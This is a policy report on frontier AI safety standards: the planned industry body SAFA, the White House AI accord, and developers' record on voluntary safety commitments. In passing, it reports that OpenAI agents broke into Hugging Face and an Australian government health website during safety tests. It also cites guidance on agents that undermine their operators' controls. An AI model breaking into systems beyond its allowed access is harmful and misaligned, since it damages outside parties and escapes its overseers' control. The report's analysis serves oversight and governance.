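# Frontier AI safety standards without the United States government

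## What is a frontier AI safety standard, and what can a government add to it?

A frontier AI safety standard is a written, shared specification of what frontier developers should do, measure or report to keep their models from causing severe harm. Frontier developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A standard is binding only when a contract, a law or a buyer requires it.

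Who should write and back these standards became a practical question in the United States in September 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Whether the plan can work depends largely on what a government contributes to a safety standard.

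### Frontier models and their risks

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Compute is attractive because regulators can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough indicator of what the model can do. The Australian government, which announced plans for a frontier AI law in November 2026, has described frontier models as those "at the cutting edge of current technological capability" but has not given a numerical threshold, according to *Mandatory AI Safety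 And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

Cyberattack has the clearest record of the severe risks. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can do so for a criminal or as an agent, a system in which the model carries out a long series of actions with little human input. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code, during a safety test in 2026, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics.

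With biological and chemical weapons, the worry is "uplift", help that takes a user beyond what they already know. A developer cannot simply block the subject. A researcher at Scale AI, which builds tests for models, explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the same synthesis procedure can be used to make a useful material or a harmful one.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the limits its operators set. Three federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have issued guidance on such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises the guidance, which covers agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules, controls or safeguards.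 The Hugging Face break-in was arguably a loss of control as much as a cyberattack.

### Four kinds of standard

A standard has to be definite enough to check, so general principles are not yet standards. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, and executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended. One principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." Most people could agree with that, but it is too vague for an auditor to fail a company for breaching it.

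A measurement standard sets out how to test. Scale AI built one example, the DualChem benchmark, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. (The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model flagged a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Scale keeps the questions private because models overfit to tests that circulate widely, after which the scores mean little. A measurement standard of this sort therefore has a public method but needs someone trustworthy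 to keep the questions secret.

A score of 67% doesn't oblige anyone to act unless a threshold standard ties it to a safeguard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name levels of capability that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. These frontier safety frameworks are individual company policies, so a shared standard would have to set common thresholds. The EU already has a shared threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it is based on compute rather than test results. Chemists can establish how well a model answers, but setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much uplift the public should accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that like-minded countries settle safety thresholds among themselves, largely because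 such standards reflect risk appetite and values.

Process standards specify who must make a decision and what they must record. Under the federal incident guidance, a developer that shuts down misbehaving agents should confirm containment before they resume work. This step could become a full process standard if it also specified which officer confirms containment and what record that officer signs. Process standards are probably the easiest kind to audit. They are also the easiest to satisfy without becoming safer, since a company can follow every step and still make bad decisions.

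Reporting standards specify which incidents a developer discloses, to whom and how quickly. After the intrusion into its health website, the Australian government called the company's disclosure inadequate. A cross-agency review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. Without an agreed deadline and list of incidents, the company can dispute the government's judgement that its disclosure was inadequate.

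*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* uses a more traditional scheme, which sorts standards into terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces. The scheme has no separate category for thresholds or incident reports. According to the paper, as of 2024 standards bodies had put most of their effort into terminology and AI in general, and rather little into frontier safety.

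### Standard, regulation and conformity assessment

Trade law has the clearest definitions. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a standard is a document from a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and compliance with it is not mandatory. If compliance is mandatory, the document is a technical regulation. Conformity assessment is any procedure for determining whether a product meets the requirements of a standard or technical regulation, such as sampling, testing, inspection, verification or accreditation. The treaty covers only products, and frontier developers often sell access to a model as a service. However, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, a Brookings Institution report (Kerry, 2024), notes that many countries apply the treaty's approach more widely.

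Take the requirement that a developer tell the government when its agents break out of their limits. In the guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, notifying government is among ten voluntary practices, and a developer that ignores it breaks no law. (A purist would call this guidance a close relative of a standard, because no standards body adopted it. It works in the same way.)

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for rapid, mandatory notification of incidents, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". It has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the law would cover.

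To begin a conformity assessment, an auditor would visit the developer, sample agent runs from its internal logs, identify those that should have led to a notice, and compare them with the notices the government received and their dates. This is harder than checking most products. A laboratory can buy a car and crash-test it, but the developer holds the logs, and an unreported incident leaves no notice to inspect.

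The three do not always occur together. For example, a company can hold a certificate for a standard that no law requires, and a legislature can enact a rule without anyone checking compliance.

### Private authors

In the United States, private bodies write most technical standards. The national standards body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation. Under ANSI, groups such as ASTM International and Underwriters Laboratories draft standards in committees of experts and affected parties. NIST helps and coordinates but, according to Kerry, does not develop standards itself.

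Federal policy favours this arrangement. In Circular A-119 (revised 2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies rather than standards unique to the government, unless that would conflict with law or be impractical. ANAB (2016), an accreditation board with ties to ANSI, gives the example of ISO/IEC 17025, a privately written standard for testing laboratories. Agencies can also make such standards binding, as the Energy Department did in 2023 with a method for testing industrial pumps. Other governments are more closely involved in standard-setting. The European Commission can request "harmonised" standards that override national ones, and in China state agencies organise the companies that draft standards.

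So it would not be unusual for private parties to write AI safety standards, but it matters more which private parties write them. OMB's definition of a consensus body includes openness, balance and due process, and OMB agreed with commenters that a key objective of balance is to stop a single interest from dominating. Under the WTO treaty's code of good practice, standards bodies should allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, though they may shorten this period when urgent safety problems arise. Three rival developers who write rules for themselves could meet these conditions, but they would have to open the process.

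### What a government can do

A government can play seven roles in a regime of standards. Two of them, convening the parties and writing a text, take few resources. NIST has done both, since a task group of its consortium commented on the incident guidance before the three agencies released it.

A government can also test models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. In car safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration performs this role fully. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI falls far short of this. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published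 by América TeVé.

A government can test a model against classified knowledge without giving that knowledge to the company. An evaluator may need such knowledge to find out, for example, whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent. But a government can also keep too much secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September.

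As a buyer, a government can write a standard into its purchasing terms and refuse suppliers that fall short, without passing a new law. In the remaining two roles, it can act as an enforcer, which penalises companies that break a rule, or as a backstop, which oversees the private body and steps in when that body fails to act. The Securities and Exchange Commission can do the latter with FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers.

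Private parties can do part of this. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that standards turn technical risks into financial ones, which insurers, investors and buyers can price, and that private auditors and insurers could compete to provide oversight. But the auditors in that scheme hold licences and certify compliance with public safety goals, so someone with authority has to grant the licences and choose the goals.

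Governments can combine these roles to participate in five degrees. A hostile government uses its powers against the regime, for instance by suing members for collusion or cutting them off from contracts. An absent government has no part in it. The United States is absent from the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which six governments and ten companies committed to common technical standards, among other things, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A tolerant government knows of the regime and lets it proceed without taking a role. The White House came close to this when it told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would step in further, as 李 relates. Tolerance helps the companies more than absence does, because it gives rivals who fear being sued for cooperating some reason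 to expect that they won't be.

A supportive government helps by convening people, writing standards, testing models, sharing secrets or acting as a buyer, but it compels nobody. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the August framework, which is support of this kind. Only a supervisory government acts as a backstop or enforcer, with the power to reject a private body's rules or to punish a company when that body will not.

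A government can play several of these roles at once. In the autumn of 2026, the United States government tolerated the companies' plan and provided support through its own tests, but it supervised neither. The phrase "without the United States government" is therefore unclear unless one specifies which role is missing.

### Six functions of a regime

Existing scorecards mostly grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates national readiness on institutions, technical evaluation, verification, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and coordination. It relies on public information, and one indicator is whether a country has a national AI safety institute. A country could satisfy that indicator with an institute that has no power over any developer. To judge a regime, one has to look at six functions that determine what it can do about a particular company.

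1. Writing the rules. The text has to be specific enough to check, and it has to keep up with the models. International standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee may start sooner.
2. Covering every relevant company. Careful developers will sign most things, and the regime matters most for the one that would rather not. Google and Meta, for example, had not signed the Paris call when Canada joined it.
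3. Getting information, including the test results and incidents that a developer would prefer to keep to itself.
4. Checking independently. Someone other than the developer runs the test or the audit, with enough access to find a problem and without depending on the developer's goodwill for the next contract.
5. Punishing breach. The penalty may be a fine, a lost customer, a higher insurance premium or expulsion, so long as it costs the company more than the breach was worth.
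6. Being accountable to the public. The people who bear the risk need to see what the regime decided and to have some means of changing it. Government involvement does not secure this automatically: CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the administration could alter or silence the centre's findings in deference to the industry.

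## What standards body are the AI companies planning, and how far is Washington absent from it?

SAFA, the private body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would write safety standards for frontier developers and decide who is qualified to audit them. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026. Almost everything public about the design comes from one article in The Information, which relied on people familiar with the plan, and from other outlets' summaries of it. The federal government has no role in SAFA, but President Trump signed a separate agreement with the same three companies and three others in September, and the White House attached deadlines to it in December. Washington is therefore not entirely absent, although the federal position includes no penalties.

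### How the plan lost its government role

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The order seems to have led to the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August. Such a review can find a dangerous capability in one model, but it doesn't give developers a common rule for what to do next.

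On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a body that could write such rules, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. He wanted the United States to lead an organisation modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, instead of creating a new federal agency. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but is still DeepMind's chair, and The National reported that he will devote more time to policy.

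The organisation would test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. Hassabis wrote that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He reasoned that the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He was open to a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

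A standards body funded by its members has a reason to be lenient with them. The current plan borrows from FINRA but lacks the backstop that US government backing could have provided, as it does for FINRA.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Hassabis endorsed it the same day and pointed readers to his July proposal. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea. Most of the details that came out afterwards were not on the record.

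The version with federal oversight got as far as a draft executive order for a public-private regulator. 李 writes that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI oversight. Stan says instead that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both are summarising The Information, and both could be right, since the executives' opposition may have weakened support within the administration. If officials were the main obstacle, new officials or another serious incident might revive the order, but if Meta and Nvidia were, someone would have to win them over first.

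After the draft stalled, with Congress moving slowly before the November midterm elections, the White House told the three companies to settle standards among themselves. The Information's report on SAFA followed on 24 September.

OpenAI was still asking for a government role that month. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called on the United States to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body, ETV Bharat reported. On 23 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council. OpenAI risks little by asking for regulation while the administration refuses to regulate, so these statements are weak evidence of what it would accept. Still, the order of events suggests that the companies fell back on a private body after efforts to create a public one failed.

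### What SAFA would do

According to 李's account, the fullest summary of the plan, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments, and run a system for certifying independent auditors. 金融界 reports that the plan emphasizes concrete testing and auditing more than general ethical principles.

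The third function probably involves the most drafting. Suppose two developers have each promised to tighten security once a model becomes dangerous at hacking. One might measure this with practice exercises, and the other with a trial against a simulated company network. Both could keep their promises yet add the extra security at quite different levels of danger. A practice standard would have to specify which test counts, what result triggers the safeguard, and what the safeguard is, and companies would find it harder to agree on those details than on the general idea of having thresholds.

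Certifying auditors could give SAFA influence even if it never punishes anyone. If customers or insurers came to expect an audit by a SAFA-certified firm, auditors would have to work as SAFA prescribes. This arrangement has a weakness, because the companies being audited would have founded the body that decides who may audit them. Auditors might also need to satisfy both SAFA and California, which enacted laws in October 2026 creating its own process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

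The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Those it considered for the leadership include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. 李 also lists Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The list includes people from both parties, which would help a body that has to outlast one administration. But 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list and that some may no longer be under consideration. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar.

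The field is small, and both people named for scientific adviser have ties that could create conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and would be an obvious candidate for SAFA's certification. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Either would bring rare expertise but would need clear rules on those conflicts.

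Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group they founded with Microsoft. The planners want SAFA to be better able to put standards into practice and to take a direct part in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry.

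### What the companies have not settled

The companies have not decided who will belong to SAFA. According to 李, SAFA would probably leave Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, out of the first round of evaluations. Their models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would choose.

So the definition of "frontier" would also determine which competitors SAFA's rules cover. With a low threshold, SAFA could ask small developers for tests they can't easily afford, while a high one could leave a dangerous model just below it. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who had no part in writing its rules. Even before the details of SAFA appeared, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American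 laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says he accepts the need for guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them.

SAFA can use a capability threshold to decide which companies it ought to cover, but those companies would still have to join. That is a problem for bringing Meta in later, because SAFA can decide that a Meta model needs an evaluation, but Meta has not agreed to submit to one. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers that each company take responsibility for its own products.

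The working group has also not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want SAFA to run evaluations in addition to CAISI's. ETV Bharat reported similar doubts about CAISI's technical expertise. It is also undecided how the two would divide the work and whether they would duplicate each other's tests. If SAFA tested models, one industry-backed body would write the standard, apply it and certify the outsiders who check the result. Otherwise, SAFA would rely on CAISI and private evaluators for the evidence its standards need.

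Nobody has described what sanctions SAFA could impose on a member that broke a rule, or whether a member could leave. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out". The comparison with FINRA is least helpful here, because FINRA's powers rest on federal law and SAFA would have to get its own from its members.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, six technology executives signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* identifies them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. The six include both executives who had publicly opposed federal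 oversight.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text clause by clause. The accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Zuckerberg's position. Four promises follow, which had no deadlines until members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported the deadlines that the White House announced after the meeting.

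| Clause | Promise made in September | Deadline announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
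| External review | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Appoint an independent committee of directors to receive reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" for the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first clause covers a model's training as well as its later use. This is sensible, since agents have broken into outside systems during tests of unreleased models. Companies promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause does not specify how much monitoring is enough. The "minimum internal standards" due in January might, but the White House has not said whether all six companies will adopt the same minimum or each will write its own.

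The second clause requires the internal team to monitor the company and ensure that it fixes the problems the team finds. The team has no stated power to stop a training run or delay a release, so its authority will depend on what each company's managers give it.

The external review is the most valuable of the four and also the easiest to weaken, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. If a developer chose to review one in every thousand agent runs, an auditor could confirm that it reviews exactly that share and give it a clean report, although a dangerous run would probably slip through. To fail the developer, the auditor would need an outside standard for how many runs to review. The accord contains no such standard, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides neither a common government-appointed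 auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method.

The December announcement describes the auditor's job a little differently, as monitoring "model safety". If the White House means this literally, the auditor would have to examine the models, which is a larger task than checking controls. But the wording may just be loose.

The board committee in the fourth clause is useful because directors can overrule managers who want to release a model quickly. But the directors owe their duties to the company, and the accord doesn't require them to publish anything they learn. In January, an outsider could confirm that the committee had met but might not find out what it heard.

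After the four promises, the accord commits the companies to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". This overlaps with SAFA's main purpose and creates a second forum with twice as many companies, whose first deadlines fall in the same weeks in which the planners hope to launch SAFA. The two could work well together, with the six companies agreeing to minimum controls and SAFA writing the detailed tests and certifying the auditors. They could also compete, because a company that found SAFA's rules too strict could point to its compliance with the accord, which the president signed. Nothing public explains how the two will relate.

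The signatories say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date or condition for doing so. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same principles, so lawmakers would have a text to work from if the politics change.

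No one announced a way to enforce the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other". He argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. He also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use the models for harm, but a company could violate any part of the accord without anyone misusing its models.

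### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body, on 4 October, five days after ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Its work includes safety, since it must report on risks as well as opportunities, but Trump described its purpose as coordinating federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

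Crowell & Moring report that four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They are to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, and report within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027, one day after the accord's last deadline.

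The Force's announced tasks are to coordinate, consult and write a report. None of these lets it approve a standard or punish a company, but its leaders have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson's inclusion is notable because Trump had left the FTC off his list of enforcers on 29 September, as Duball observed. By December the Force's members were also meeting the accord's signatories to discuss how they would carry out their promises.

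The signs mostly suggest that Washington would accept a self-regulatory organisation such as SAFA. The White House asked the three companies to agree on standards, the accord commits six to meet for the same purpose, and Trump has praised the developers' "self-policing". But none of this is formal permission, and the president's praise would not necessarily protect SAFA's members in court. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

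Trump has also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work. Such a committee could become the backstop that SAFA lacks if it had the power to reject a weak standard, but otherwise it would be just another advisory body.

### Where the federal government stands

On the scale of participation, the government still only tolerates SAFA, since it has not taken a seat, offered money or promised to recognise the result. It goes further with the accord, which it supports. The president signed it, the White House brought the companies together, and officials obtained deadlines from them. A company that has hired no auditor by 31 December will have missed a date that the White House published.

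The deadlines are also the closest the government has come to supervising the companies. A supervisor would need to know whether each company had met them and be able to act if one hadn't. The White House can ask companies whether they complied and publicly embarrass those that didn't, which might work on a developer that wants good relations with the administration. It has not announced a procedure for doing either. The companies also control the commitments' most important terms, including the choice of auditor and, so far, the content of the minimum standards.

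This support could also disappear quickly, because it depends on a one-page document and the president's continuing interest. Federal policy went from a plan for government review in June 2026 to praise for self-policing in September. A private body that relied on White House encouragement to bring in Meta or xAI would have no right to that encouragement if the president lost interest or sided with a company that objected.

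## How well have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Frontier developers have kept many of the easier promises they have made since 2023, such as describing what their models can do. They have loosened some of the hardest ones, including pledges to stop work on a model they could not make safe. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training when no law required them to. This record is probably the best guide to how SAFA and the White House accord would work, since both depend on the same companies and neither has a stated penalty for breaking it.

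### The commitments since 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

| Arrangement | What it asked of companies | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
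| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and other companies, protect model weights, report capabilities and limits publicly, and four other promises | No one; the White House set up no monitoring |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Share information about risks and develop technical guidance | The members themselves |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Develop a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks | The companies themselves |
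| Frontier safety frameworks, from 2023 | Test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold | Mostly the company that wrote the framework |

(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that under all these commitments the developers define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results. Anthropic is a partial exception, because a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its framework's main procedures.

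### What the scorecards measured

Academics and non-profit organisations have done most of the outside checking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them. For each indicator, a company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the required action. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

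The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Some of these points were too easy to earn. For example, most companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, but many of them had no models that produced either. Some zeros were harsh because several signatories mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. A company with weights to protect might also sensibly keep its security measures secret.

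Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The Forum's guidance may have helped, but companies that were already doing this work may also have been more likely to join. The study can't separate these explanations, and it can't show what the signatories would have done without the commitments.

A company can also score well by keeping promises that require little of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore graded the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

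The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding benchmark for a young field. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. SAFA could therefore improve most frameworks a good deal just by requiring what at least one developer already promises. It would have more trouble with the vague language in many frameworks, which only commit a company to act "as appropriate", or to something it "may consider".

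The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more of what companies do. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Four of the nine had no published safety framework, although they received some credit for signing related commitments.

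The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are fair reasons to treat the letter grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

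All three scorecards mostly grade what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are true, because it can't verify them. A careful company that discloses little would therefore score badly, while a company with poor safety practices could score well by publishing excellent documents.

Most of the evidence about the companies' conduct comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework and listed four shortfalls. One was that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. The delay was trivial and the explanation is reasonable, but the company that missed the deadline had also set it and decided how much missing it mattered.

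### How the promises changed

Companies revise their frameworks often, so a score can soon be out of date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, the gains outnumber the losses by about 250 to 230. But this count gives a new promise to publish a report the same weight as a dropped promise to pause, so it can't show whether the frameworks became safer overall.

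*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* is more favourable and describes companies as moving from principles toward specific requirements. Some revisions, however, have made commitments less specific. Google DeepMind once described one of its thresholds for AI research as "substantially accelerating" progress, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. A later version dropped the number and the dates, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". An auditor could try to test for a doubling, but would struggle to say when progress had accelerated "substantially".

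Readers would often have missed such changes. Developers that published accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% of them even in general terms. They did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The exact figures are uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human coded independently of Zhu.

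### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to cross a capability threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund stress in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force. But it turned some stronger future safeguards, including protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to adopt those only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

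In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Federal politics.** Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress there.
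- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Competition made these commitments harder to keep. Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped training models, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop, according to Futurism.

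Critics replied that the pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on Anthropic's judgement at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

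People also dispute how firm the pledge ever was. From the policy's second version, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. But many people had understood the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Both accounts can be true, in which case the company benefited from a promise that sounded stronger than its text.

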